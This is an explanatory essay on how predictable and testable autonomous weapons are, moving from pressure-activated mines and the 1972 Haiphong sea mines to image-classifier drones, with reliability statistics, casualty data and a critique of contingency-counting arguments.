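# Predictability and testing of autonomous weapons, from simple mines to complex AI systems

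## What do predictability and testability mean for an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and strikes targets without human intervention. The person who activates it usually also decides where and for how long it operates. The United States Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, has worked this way for decades, and armed forces now give similar functions to small drones. Because nobody approves each strike, users have to gain confidence in the weapon beforehand, by knowing how it works and by testing it. Testing can provide far more confidence in some weapons than in others.

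In Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI in War* (2019), Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, wrote that a land mine can be described as autonomous because it explodes when something presses its sensor, with no human involved. It needs little testing because people understand almost all of its contingencies, meaning the combinations of sensor readings and surroundings to which it must respond. Marks argued that as a system becomes more complicated, it gets harder to analyse everything it might do, and so harder to answer what he considered the central question, whether it will perform well in all possible contingencies.

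Marks gave further reasons why autonomous weapons are hard to test. Developers can drive an autonomous car for long distances on real roads, with a person aboard who can intervene, and hardly anyone is trying to make it crash. Weapons developers cannot practise in real wars in the same way, so they have to rely on war games and simulations, and in a real war an intelligent enemy will look for situations the designers missed. Marks added that the software cannot check itself because computer programs cannot analyse themselves. That claim is too strong. Theory rules out a program that could settle such questions about every other program, but engineers do verify particular properties of particular programs. Marks still thought states should develop autonomous weapons as a deterrent rather than ban them.

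The core of this is plausible, but the wording is imprecise. "Little testing is needed" might mean that the mine's mechanism is predictable or that the people who lay the mine can foresee what it will do to others, and someone could accept one of these and reject the other. "Complicated" might refer to the number of parts, the amount of software or the number of situations that make a difference. Few machines of any kind have met the standard of performing well in *all* contingencies.

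### Is a mine an autonomous weapon?

Even Marks's starting point is contested. The main forum for the argument is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), characterises such a system as an integrated set of one or more weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human operator intervening. This defines the system by what it does, whether or not it contains artificial intelligence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons contain none, while a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator.

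The group revised this wording before adopting a final report in September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

A mine engages a target, and it arguably selects one, in the thin sense that its sensor determines which passer-by sets off the charge. A pressure plate probably doesn't identify anything, because it registers only weight. Whether a mine can "identify, select and engage" therefore depends largely on the word "identify". An earlier version of the draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the session. The chair later put "identify" back, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records. The December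 draft does not mention mines, and the group left itself room to exclude certain types of system later.

Other definitions more clearly include or exclude mines. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) called for a treaty covering every system in which sensor processing, and not a human, determines the object of attack. Read literally, that includes mines, whose fuzes do a very crude kind of sensor processing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes close to including them too. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same words.

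At a 2017 meeting, the United Kingdom took a narrow view of what counts as an autonomous system. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* summarises it as a system that can understand a high level of intent and take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. No mine can do this. Norway's working definition at the same meeting was much broader, but it also excluded mines because it included searching for targets, which mines do not do. A 2018 list of delegations' suggestions, held by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, ranges from a rules-based system with an autonomous mode to one that goes into "a complex adaptive self-learning mode" after launch.

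Much of this disagreement probably arises because the definitions serve different purposes. A diplomat drafting new rules has a reason to leave mines out, since the 1980 convention already has a protocol on them. The broad definition works better for comparing how well people can test weapons, because it puts mines, the simplest devices in which a sensor rather than a person triggers the strike, on the same scale as the most elaborate drones.

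### Three weapons along the scale

The pressure-activated mine lies in the ground and fires when the load on its plate passes a set threshold.

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until its receiver picks up radar emissions it is programmed to seek, then dives on the source. Engineers wrote its targeting rules in advance, but the enemy decides where to put its radars and when to turn them on.

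The last of the three is a type of drone, rather than a single product, that uses a trained image classifier to recognise targets through its camera. An image classifier is a program that has learned from many labelled pictures to tell, say, a tank from a lorry. Engineers call such a part a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules written by a person. A characteristic concern with learned components is distribution shift, a difference between the data used in training or testing and the conditions met in use. For example, a classifier that has seen tanks only in summer may recognise them poorly in snow.

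### Four properties that share one word

People mean quite different things when they call a weapon "predictable". In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) distinguished predictability, which requires AI to do what people expect, from understandability, which requires it to do so for intelligible reasons. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged that both terms remained significantly ambiguous. Negotiators have treated reliability as a further requirement. The draft report of July 2026 listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but references to all four were gone from the final version, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

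Predictability itself needs dividing once more, because "what people expect" can concern the device or the outcome.

*Technical predictability* is how consistently a device gives the expected response to a given input. Engineers can test it on a bench by applying the same load to the same fuze many times and checking whether it responds the same way.

*Operational predictability* is how well a weapon's users can foresee whom or what it will strike, where and when. Bench tests cannot establish this, because it depends on who or what the weapon encounters in use. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports the ICRC's comparison with a bullet, whose path is distinct and foreseeable once someone has aimed and fired. Anews explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where.

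In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Ireland's delegate argued that the operator's original assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. The debate was about a proposed exception for weapons that attack a specific group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript of the chair's later explanation, the exception covers groups that the planners have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation, but not a class of objects from which the system chooses. An operator who sends Harpy against whatever radars may appear has named a class, so the exception would not apply. In effect, the exception rests on operational predictability, because it depends on how much the planners already know about what the weapon will hit.

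*Reliability* is how often the weapon performs its intended function under stated conditions. It is the easiest of these properties to express as a number and to mistake for the others. If 99 out of 100 mines in a batch explode when a sufficient load presses on them, the mines are reliable and technically predictable. But the soldier who lays one cannot tell whether it will kill an enemy scout next week or a farmer ten years later. Killing the farmer would be a wrongful engagement, meaning a strike on a person or object that the user did not intend or the law does not allow, even though every component worked as designed.

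A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable, though this case is less familiar. Imagine a missile that steers only by an enemy radar's signal and keeps no memory of where the signal came from. If the crew switches the radar off in time, the missile misses. Against an alert crew it may miss on most shots, which makes it unreliable, but an officer who knows whether the radar will stay on can predict the result of each shot.

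*Understandability* is whether people can explain why a system responded as it did. Anyone can do this for the mine, which detonates when the load exceeds the threshold. Testers may establish over thousands of pictures that an image classifier recognises tanks nine times in ten and still not know which features of a picture determine its answer. A system can also be understandable but hard to predict. An engineer may know every rule in Harpy's software and still be unable to say what the munition will strike on a given afternoon, because that depends on which radar operators decide to transmit.

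None of these properties makes a weapon acceptable by itself. Kate Conroy, who works on the ethics of military AI, argued at a Red Cross conference that what counts as predictable enough is likely to be subjective and to vary with military objectives, and that a focus on predictability is unlikely to prevent the worst outcomes (Conroy, 2024, *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*). In her view, some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current conflicts came from operations that humans had planned meticulously, with limited AI that did exactly as they asked. This is a fair objection to treating predictability as a moral guarantee, but a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects still cannot take much care over them.

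### Complexity of behaviour

Marks's word "complicated" also needs a more precise definition. The relevant property for testing is *behavioural complexity*, the number of distinct situations that can change what the weapon does, counting its inputs, internal states, surroundings and interactions with other systems and people. For an idealised mine, the relevant facts are whether it is armed and whether enough weight is on the plate. For the drone with a classifier, they include the light, the weather, the angle of view, the paint on the vehicle and any covering the enemy has put on it.

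A weapon's mechanical complexity and destructive power are separate from how hard its possible behaviour is to survey. A nuclear-armed ballistic missile has a vast number of parts and can destroy a city, but it flies to coordinates that people chose before launch, and comparatively little that happens in flight changes its intended destination. A small drone with a camera has few moving parts and may carry less explosive than an anti-tank mine, but its possible behaviour is far harder to survey.

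A weapon's degree of autonomy is also distinct from its complexity. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) ranks weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". Some need a person to complete the action, some act while a person stands ready to intervene, and some select and engage targets unaided once activated. Its examples of the last kind include a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. That gun has as much autonomy as any weapon in the ranking, yet its rule is hardly more complex than the mine's. A drone with the most intricate classifier available might only suggest targets to a pilot, who decides on each shot. Its autonomy would be low, but testers would find it just as hard to work out what the classifier does. Conroy cites the close-in weapon system, the class of ship's gun to which Phalanx belongs, as evidence that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly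 reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. That reliability seems to depend largely on the range being narrow.

*Testability*, finally, is how far a feasible amount of testing can establish what the weapon will do in use. In these terms, Marks claims that testability falls as behavioural complexity rises. At the simple extreme, testing can be exhaustive, meaning that it covers every contingency, or every class of contingencies known to produce the same response. Grouping contingencies into classes makes exhaustive testing practicable. Testers do not need to try a mine with every possible boot, because the mechanism gives good reason to think that boots of equal weight, pressing in the same way, have equal effects. Understandability therefore matters to testers as well as to lawyers and commanders. Without some understanding of why a weapon responds as it does, testers cannot be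 sure which situations will produce the same response, so a successful trial is secure evidence only about the situation in which it took place.

When testers cannot cover every situation, they take a sample and try to match it to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. A car's profile is fairly stable because traffic changes little from one year to the next, but an enemy can change part of a weapon's profile. If enemy soldiers discover that a drone fails to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting, they will put that netting on every vehicle they have, and a situation that made up one trial in a thousand will become the usual one in combat.

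## How fully can a pressure-activated mine be understood before it is laid?

Once armed, a pressure-activated mine has one input, the load on its plate, and one irreversible output, the explosion. Its whole rule is "fire if the load is at least T", where T is the threshold.

A pressure-activated mine's firing rule is unusually easy to test, partly because a mine that fires under one load would also have fired under any heavier one. Testers therefore learn about loads they never applied. If a hundred mines all fire at 120 units, testers would learn almost nothing from trying another hundred at 150.

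Engineers can reset an inert fuze and test it again, but test-firing a live mine destroys it. What they know about a laid mine is therefore statistical and comes from tests of other mines in the same batch.

### The trigger curve

Parts vary slightly in manufacture, so no two mines in a batch have exactly the same threshold. A common model treats the thresholds as following a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s, which measures their spread. A mine picked at random fires at load x if its own threshold is x or less. The chance of this is

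P(fire at load x) = Φ((x − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its centre. Suppose that m = 100 and s = 10, in abstract units that correspond to no real mine.

| Load | Standard deviations from the mean | Chance of firing |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 80 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 90 | −1 | 15.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 110 | +1 | 84.1% |
| 120 | +2 | 97.7% |
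| 130 | +3 | 99.9% |

The spread s is a fairly direct measure of technical predictability. If s were 2, the chance of firing would rise from 0.1% to 99.9% between loads of 94 and 106, and a user could treat the threshold as sharp. With s = 10, the same rise takes 60 units, and nobody can say whether a particular mine will fire at a load within that range.

The curve also doesn't show whether the chance of firing reflects differences between mines or variation in how each mine responds from one step to the next. At a load of 90, the chance of firing is about 16%. It may be that 16 mines in every 100 have a threshold below 90 and will fire at the first step, while the other 84 will never fire at that load. Or every mine may have a 16% chance of firing at each step. For a person who crosses the same mine ten times, the risk is still 16% if the thresholds are fixed, but about 82% if each step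 is independent (1 − 0.841¹⁰). Firing each mine once gives the same data either way. Loading resettable fuzes repeatedly can help to distinguish the two cases, and real mines presumably lie somewhere in between.

The effect of very light loads is harder to predict. The bell curve puts the chance of firing at 60 units at about 1 in 32,000, but few testers will ever load 32,000 mines to check. Another bell-shaped curve, the logistic, with the same mean and standard deviation, gives nearly the same chances in the middle of the range (14% at a load of 90, 2.6% at 80). At 60, a load the mine should ignore, it gives about 1 in 1,400, more than twenty times the bell curve's figure. A few dozen firings could not show which curve is right.

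### Estimating the curve from twenty mines

The up-and-down method requires fewer mines than testing large groups at each of several loads and plotting the results. Testing large groups uses many mines at loads where the outcome is hardly in doubt. Explosives researchers used the up-and-down method during the Second World War, and the statisticians W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood set out its mathematics in *A Method for Obtaining and Analyzing Sensitivity Data* (1948).

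The tester picks a starting load near the best guess for m and a step about as large as the best guess for s, then applies the starting load to one mine. If the mine fires, the load for the next one is a step lower, and otherwise it is a step higher. The loads therefore vary around m, even though the tester does not know m beforehand.

Imagine twenty mines, a starting load of 100 and a step of 10. Ten mines fire: one at 90, four at 100, four at 110 and one at 120. The other ten do not: one at 80, four at 90, four at 100 and one at 110. The average load is 105 among the mines that fired and 95 among those that did not, and the midpoint, 100, is the estimate of m. For s, Dixon and Mood's approximation uses the variance V of the loads at which mines fired, which here is 65, and the step d:

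s ≈ 1.62 × (V/d + 0.029d) = 1.62 × (6.5 + 0.29) ≈ 11

Testing twenty mines gave fairly good estimates of both m and s, though the standard error of m is about 3.5 units and the estimate of s is even less precise. The method needs few trials because it keeps nearly all of them close to m, so it gives almost no direct evidence about very light or very heavy loads. These loads matter most in practice, since the people who lay a mine want it to fire almost always under a heavy load and almost never under a light one.

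### How many successes in a row?

To establish reliability under a heavy load, testers can choose the load, apply it to a number of mines and require every one to detonate. They can use a short argument to work out how many mines they need.

Let R be the reliability they want to demonstrate. If the batch had a true reliability of exactly R, and each mine's result were independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row would be Rⁿ. A worse batch would have a smaller chance. To claim reliability of at least R with confidence C, the testers need this chance to be no more than 1 − C:

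Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln R is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 299 successes and no failures. The minimum number of tests is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.07, rounded up.

| Reliability to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

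The number of mines that testers need to fire without a failure, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below a given limit, is about three divided by that limit. Each tenfold reduction in the limit, such as from 1% to 0.1%, therefore requires about ten times as many mines.

The 95% confidence level means that a batch with a reliability of 99% or less would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a batch that passes is at least 99% reliable. Good batches can also easily fail. A batch whose true reliability is exactly 99% will fail about 95% of the time, and to have a 95% chance of passing, a batch must have a failure rate of only about one in 5,800. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials instead of 299.

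The same formula works for unwanted firings if "success" means that a mine does not fire under a light load. In both cases, the result holds only for the conditions of the trial, so a batch's passing when new and dry does not show that it would pass when old and waterlogged. Still, a state that makes mines by the million can easily carry out a few hundred test firings, and few other weapons reveal so much about the device for so little work.

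### What the load leaves out

Marks defended the mine in Mind Matters by arguing that its action is "well known to those who planted it". The trigger curve and the firing trials support him on how the mine responds to a load, but they don't show who or what will apply that load, which is what the people who lay the mine care about.

On the illustrative curve, a soldier or a farmer who puts 130 units on the plate has a 99.9% chance of setting off the mine. A small child has a lower chance, but a child carrying water may put as much weight on it as a slight adult. Designers can set the threshold so high that someone on foot will not normally reach it, which is roughly how anti-vehicle mines spare pedestrians. A high threshold does not protect the passengers of a bus that drives where the user expected a tank. More testing would not help either, because the mechanism has no fault to find.

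In the 2026 edition of its Landmine Monitor, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total in five years, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of the civilian casualties whose age was on record were children, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). ICBL (2025) had counted 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024.

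Besides pressure-activated mines, these totals include explosive remnants of war, such as shells that were fired but failed to explode. The largest category was improvised mines that the victim sets off, by pressure or by disturbing a tripwire. Arab News puts their toll at 1,530. The campaign does not learn of every casualty, and its experts say the true number is probably higher, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026). Armed forces also have reasons not to disclose their losses, which may inflate the civilian share. But even if the true number of non-civilian victims were three times the recorded number, civilians would still make up nearly two-thirds of the total.

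The casualty figures do not include mines that never hurt anyone, so they cannot be used to estimate the probability that a particular mine will injure a civilian. They do show that the user's intention when laying a mine is a poor guide to who eventually steps on it.

Syria is the clearest case of a mine's operational profile changing after it is laid. Casualties there rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) links the rise to people returning to contaminated land, which they began to do in large numbers after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. A mine laid during the fighting could have kept exactly the same trigger curve throughout, but where some of the people passing it had once been combatants, nearly all were now families going home. In Myanmar, which recorded the most casualties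 of any country (1,891), government forces and their opponents are still laying mines, so new contamination accounts for much more of the harm than in Syria.

Children are more likely than adults to pick up explosive items on purpose, often mistaking them for toys, according to the campaign's report as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Calculations of body weight do not account for this behavior. Testers who load the plate from above in a controlled way have not tested what happens when a child digs up the mine and carries it to a friend.

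A defender of Marks could reply that users can also control who encounters a mine by fencing, marking and mapping the minefield, posting guards, and clearing it when the fighting ends. Users who do all this may be able to foresee the victims quite well. This is a good reply, but the outcome is then predictable because of the fence and the guards, and it stays predictable for as long as someone keeps them in place.

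### Years in the ground

Many mines remain live for decades after a war, as the Süddeutsche Zeitung article notes. In that time, metal corrodes, plastic cracks, and water and soil get inside. Some old mines stop working. Others still fire, but not necessarily under the same load as when they were new.

As a mine ages, the m and s of its trigger curve drift, and the drift varies with the soil. Suppose that ageing leaves the mean threshold at 100 but widens the spread from 10 to 25, because some mechanisms have stiffened and others have weakened. The chance of firing at a load of 120 falls from 98% to 79%, which makes the mine less effective as a weapon. The chance at a load of 60 rises from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 18, so the mine is also more dangerous to something light. The acceptance trials would not reveal either change. Testers can speed up ageing with heat and damp, but they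 have to assume that a few months of harsh treatment resemble thirty years in a particular field.

Mines can also move after they are laid. In May 2014, floods and landslides in Bosnia and Herzegovina shifted mines left over from the war of the 1990s and swept away some of the signs that marked them. After the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine collapsed in June 2023, the water carried mines downstream. Even an accurate minefield map then shows only the mines' original positions. A displaced mine's trigger may still work as designed, but the mine now threatens people whom nobody considered when choosing the site.

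Designers have tried to reduce the problem by limiting the mine's life. A self-destruct device blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation leaves it unable to fire once an essential component, typically a battery, runs down. The 1996 rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set targets for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days, once self-deactivation has had time to take effect.

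By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating the 30-day figure at 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row, while the 120-day figure takes 2,995. The difference matters because users lay mines in large numbers. If they lay a million mines and one in a thousand stays live, a thousand live mines remain, and nobody knows which ones they are.

The best-known comparison of test results with field performance comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Department of Defense claimed that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves on time, which would have left about a dozen. In *Military Operations* (2002), the US General Accounting Office reported that a clearance contractor had found about 1,700 in one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield. That is 1.4% of all the mines used, against a claimed failure rate of 0.01%. Some of the 1,700 may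 have broken on landing or never armed, and most had probably lost battery power long before they were found, so the figure does not show that all of them could still have killed a passer-by. It still suggests that the mines behaved very differently in the desert than in trials, and clearance teams had to treat every one as live.

### The sea mines of 1972

When the United States mined North Vietnamese waters in 1972, it thought hard about the effects and largely got what it wanted. Many of these sea mines had a magnetic sensor instead of a land mine's pressure plate. A steel ship disturbs the magnetic field around it, and the mine explodes when it detects a suitable change. Much as in a pressure-activated mine, one kind of reading leads to one irreversible response.

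In May 1972 the US Navy began dropping mines into the approaches to Haiphong, the country's main port. It warned shipping and set the mines to arm three days later to give vessels time to leave. Greer (1997), in *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that no ships entered after that and those already in port stayed there. The mines were set to neutralise themselves in under six months, and most did so on schedule. The operation supports the view that simple weapons have foreseeable effects, but the prediction succeeded because ships' captains read the warning and believed it, which a farmer's child near a land mine cannot be expected to do.

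On 17 July two explosions, six seconds apart, damaged the American destroyer USS *Warrington* off the North Vietnamese coast. Nobody was seriously injured, but inspectors judged the ship unfit for further service. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Easter Offensive* (2022), fragments in the wreckage came from American Mk 36 Destructor mines, and the Navy announced in December that the ship had set off two of them. Some speculated that a pilot had jettisoned the mines there without telling anyone. Another account says the *Warrington* ignored a warning and sailed into a known jettison area. Two weeks later the destroyer *Hollister* set off two more mines, with much less damage. In both cases the mines detected a ship, as designed, but the ship belonged to the side that had laid them.

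#### What the aircrew saw on 4 August

On 4 August 1972, the crew of a Navy Task Force 77 aircraft flying near a minefield off Hon La, well south of Haiphong, saw 20 to 25 explosions in the water in about 30 seconds. They also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud, which suggest that more mines had just exploded on the seabed. There were no ships nearby that could have triggered them. The Conversation's *Blasts from the past* reports that investigators could rule out the mines' self-destruct timers, because the shortest setting still had 30 days to run.

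On 15 August Admiral Bernard Clarey, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, asked about a hypothesis that solar activity had caused the detonations. Naval investigators consulted space scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in Boulder, Colorado. They eventually concluded, with "a high degree of probability", that the solar storm had set off the Destructors. The Navy's account of the campaign, *The Mining of North Vietnam, 8 May 1972 to 14 January 1973* (1975), was secret for years.

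The episode then received little attention from scientists until Delores Knipp of the University of Colorado Boulder and three colleagues described it in *On the Little-Known Consequences of the 4 August 1972 Ultra-Fast Coronal Mass Ejecta* (2018), in the journal *Space Weather*. Knipp said in CU Boulder's *1972 solar storm triggered Vietnam War mystery* (2018) that space scientists had not known about the mines, and the work on power grids had appeared in engineering journals.

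A violent solar flare on 4 August threw out a cloud of magnetised gas, known as a coronal mass ejection, which reached Earth in a record 14.6 hours. The solar wind normally takes two to three days, but earlier eruptions had apparently cleared the cloud's path. When it struck, it disturbed the Earth's magnetic field, and Knipp thinks the changes were probably large enough to meet the mines' conditions for firing (Griffin, 2018, *Powerful solar storm likely detonated mines during Vietnam War*). If so, the sensors detected a real change in the field and the mines fired as designed.

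#### Two dozen mines or four thousand?

Some accounts of the storm mention a couple of dozen detonations, and others mention more than 4,000. The smaller figure is what the aircrew could see at one minefield in half a minute, while the larger is an estimate for the whole campaign.

The two figures also rest on different evidence. The aircrew's count comes from direct observation and is recorded in the Navy's own report. The source of the 4,000 is less clear. Griffin attributes it to the Navy's investigation, citing Knipp. SlashGear's *Major solar storm detonated US Navy sea mines during Vietnam War* traces it to the memoirs of a chief petty officer, Michael Gonzales, which Knipp and her colleagues quote. A sailor's recollection is weaker evidence than an official tally, though he may have been repeating one.

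Greer's history, written two decades before the *Space Weather* paper, offers some support for a large total. It records that an electromagnetic disturbance "from a sunspot" detonated a large number of mines, which the Navy then had to replace. Losing two dozen out of thousands would hardly have been worth mentioning. Over 11,000 mines were eventually laid in the waters near Haiphong, so 4,000 would be equivalent to more than a third of them. That figure is high but plausible, and it is unconfirmed. It seems safe to say that dozens exploded, and many more probably did.

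#### How a one-sensor weapon surprised its users

Geophysicists already knew that solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but according to The Conversation, it was unclear whether it could do so strongly enough to set off a mine. The Destructor responded to changes in the magnetic field, which its users had come to treat as signs of a ship. A bench test could have shown how the mine responds to a given disturbance. But to choose the right one to test, someone had to ask what besides a ship might change the field off Vietnam, and how strongly.

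Even a tester who had thought of solar storms might have chosen the wrong ones to test against. Scientists commonly rank magnetic storms by the Dst index, which is more negative when the disturbance is stronger. The Conversation gives −125 nanotesla for the August 1972 storm that set off the mines, compared with −222 for a storm in 2015 and −383 for one in 2003. The 1972 storm was ordinary by this measure, but it arrived exceptionally suddenly, and a sensor built to detect a passing ship may well respond more to abrupt change than to the depth of the disturbance that Dst records. Researchers are still studying why the storm was so extreme in some respects but so ordinary in its Dst value.

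The detonations also violated an assumption behind the 299 successes in a row, that each mine's result is independent of the others. If trials had shown that one mine in a thousand goes off without a target during its time in the water, a planner would expect to lose about four from a field of 4,000, scattered over months. But a solar storm reaches every mine at once, so hundreds or thousands may fire together. Bench-firing mines separately, however many were tested, would not reveal this unless the testers recreated the common cause. SlashGear reports that the Navy replaced the mines with others that solar activity would not affect, which dealt only with the cause it had discovered.

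How far Marks is right depends on what counts as a contingency. If a contingency is a reading at the sensor, he is close to right, because a modest set of tests can establish how a simple mine responds to nearly every reading it will receive, at least while it is new. But anyone concerned with who gets hurt must also count whatever produces the reading, including returning refugees, floods, a friendly destroyer and solar activity, and testing the mine does not help to complete that list. The engineers who built the Destructor could probably have predicted its response to the disturbance of 4 August if someone had shown them the magnetic record beforehand.

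## How fast does the number of situations grow as a weapon becomes more complex?

A pressure-activated mine has few possible readings. The number grows quickly when a weapon has more sensors and has to work in more kinds of surroundings. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) calculates how quickly. It measures a system's complexity by the number of its sensors and the number of environments or situations in which it has to perform, which is close to behavioural complexity, and then counts the contingencies. The paper is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence and uses a washing machine as its running example, but the arithmetic applies to any machine with sensors.

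In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2021), Marks said that as complexity increases linearly, the ways things can go wrong increase exponentially. The model supports only a narrower claim about the number of situations, most of which may go well.

### The model

The washing machine has two sensors. One measures the load as light or heavy, and the other measures the water as mildly dirty or dirty, so the machine faces four situations. A tester can list each situation in a row and mark it 1 if the machine washes well and 0 if it does not.

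Let |A| be the number of sensors and s the number of levels each can report. The number of rows is then s^|A|. Two sensors with two levels give 2² = 4, and twenty such sensors give 2²⁰, which is more than a million.

The surroundings matter too. The machine may wash differently in a cold, medium or hot room, or with another detergent. If there are |E| such environmental factors with t levels each, any set of readings can occur in any combination of surroundings, and the total becomes

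contingencies = s^|A| × t^|E|

Each new sensor multiplies the number of situations by s, and each new environmental factor multiplies it by t, so the total grows exponentially with the number of sensors and factors.

The formula applies to systems that combine all their readings before acting, which Haug and colleagues call conjunctive. In a disjunctive system, the action that one sensor prompts does not depend on the others. Testers can then examine the sensors one at a time, so the readings add up instead of multiplying:

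contingencies = s|A| × t^|E|

20 sensors with two levels each now contribute 40 rows instead of about a million. The environmental part still grows exponentially, because each sensor has to work in every combination of surroundings. The article's abstract describes the growth for loosely connected systems as linear in complexity, but according to the article's equations, only the sensor part grows linearly.

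Haug and colleagues also count the possible patterns of success and failure over all the rows. There are 16 for the washing machine and about 6.7 × 10^315,652 for a system with twenty two-level sensors. This number has little bearing on testing, because a tester examines one weapon with one pattern and has to find out what that pattern is.

### A mine and a drone

Suppose that a mine's only sensor reports whether the load has reached a threshold. Four environmental factors might affect the mine: soil moisture, temperature, burial depth and age. If each factor has three levels, the mine can face 2 × 3⁴ = 162 situations.

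A drone with an image classifier might combine ten features of what it detects, such as a target's apparent size, heat and speed, each with four levels. Another eight factors, with three levels each, describe its surroundings, including the light, weather and terrain. Together, these produce 4¹⁰ × 3⁸ contingencies, or about 6.9 billion.

| | Mine | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of sensor readings | 2 | 1,048,576 |
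| Combinations of surroundings | 81 | 6,561 |
| Contingencies, readings combined | 162 | 6,879,707,136 |
| Time needed at one test a second | under 3 minutes | 218 years |
| Contingencies, sensors independent | 162 | 262,440 |
| Time needed at one test a second | under 3 minutes | 3 days |

Both weapons are illustrations, and their totals depend heavily on how finely each factor is divided. For the same drone, using two levels instead of three for each environmental factor lowers the total to 268 million, and using five raises it to 410 billion. The pattern of growth stays the same, because each new factor still multiplies the total by its number of levels.

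The figure for independent sensors is also based on the assumption that every environmental factor can affect every sensor. Fog, for example, hampers a camera but has little effect on a radio receiver. If each of ten independent sensors responded to only two of the eight factors, testers would face 10 × 4 × 3² = 360 contingencies, not 262,440. Engineers who build weapons from separate modules hope for reductions of this kind.

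### Counting pictures

The article's most extreme example is a small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, in which each pixel counts as a sensor. Haug and colleagues give each pixel 256 × 3 = 768 possible values, for 256 levels in each of three colours, and calculate that there are 768^10,000 possible images, or about 10^28,854.

The usual count is much higher. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each can take any of 256 levels regardless of the others, so the pixel has 256³ = 16,777,216 possible values. That makes about 10^72,247 images. The article instead multiplies by three, which treats the colours as independent sensors and follows the rule it reserves for disjunctive systems. This error doesn't weaken the argument, because it makes the number far too small.

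A more serious problem is that nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle. Haug and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is "overstated" in this sense, and they suggest counting only images that compress into a file below some size. The count would still be very large, because even a 1,000-byte file can take about 10^2,408 forms.

Neither number is very informative about a weapon. Making one pixel in a picture of a tank a shade darker creates a new image, but hardly anyone would call it a new situation. A useful count requires a way to decide which differences matter, which the number of pixels doesn't provide.

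### What the count leaves out

The formula gives too low a figure for the many weapons that respond to earlier events, because it treats each contingency as a single moment. Some sea mines, for example, count passing ships and explode only under a later one. If the drone's response depended on its previous set of readings as well as the current one, it would in effect have twenty features instead of ten, and about 7.2 × 10¹⁵ contingencies. A simulator running a million tests a second could finish the original list in under two hours, but would need 229 years to finish the longer one.

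Counting rows can also make a weapon look worse than it is, because every row counts once, however rare or harmless. Haug and colleagues address severity by proposing a special mark for failures with grave consequences, and they expect such failures to become more numerous as sensors and environments are added. They may well be right, but the chance that a weapon will fail depends on how often each row occurs, not just on how many rows contain a failure.

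Suppose that engineers add battery-based self-deactivation to the mine. The battery adds a factor with two levels, charged or flat. The mine's complexity, as the model measures it, rises only from five factors to six, but its contingencies double from 162 to 324. In all 162 new contingencies the battery is flat, and the mine does nothing if the self-deactivation works. The added factor therefore makes the mine less dangerous to a farmer, and a tester can treat most of the extra contingencies as a single case.

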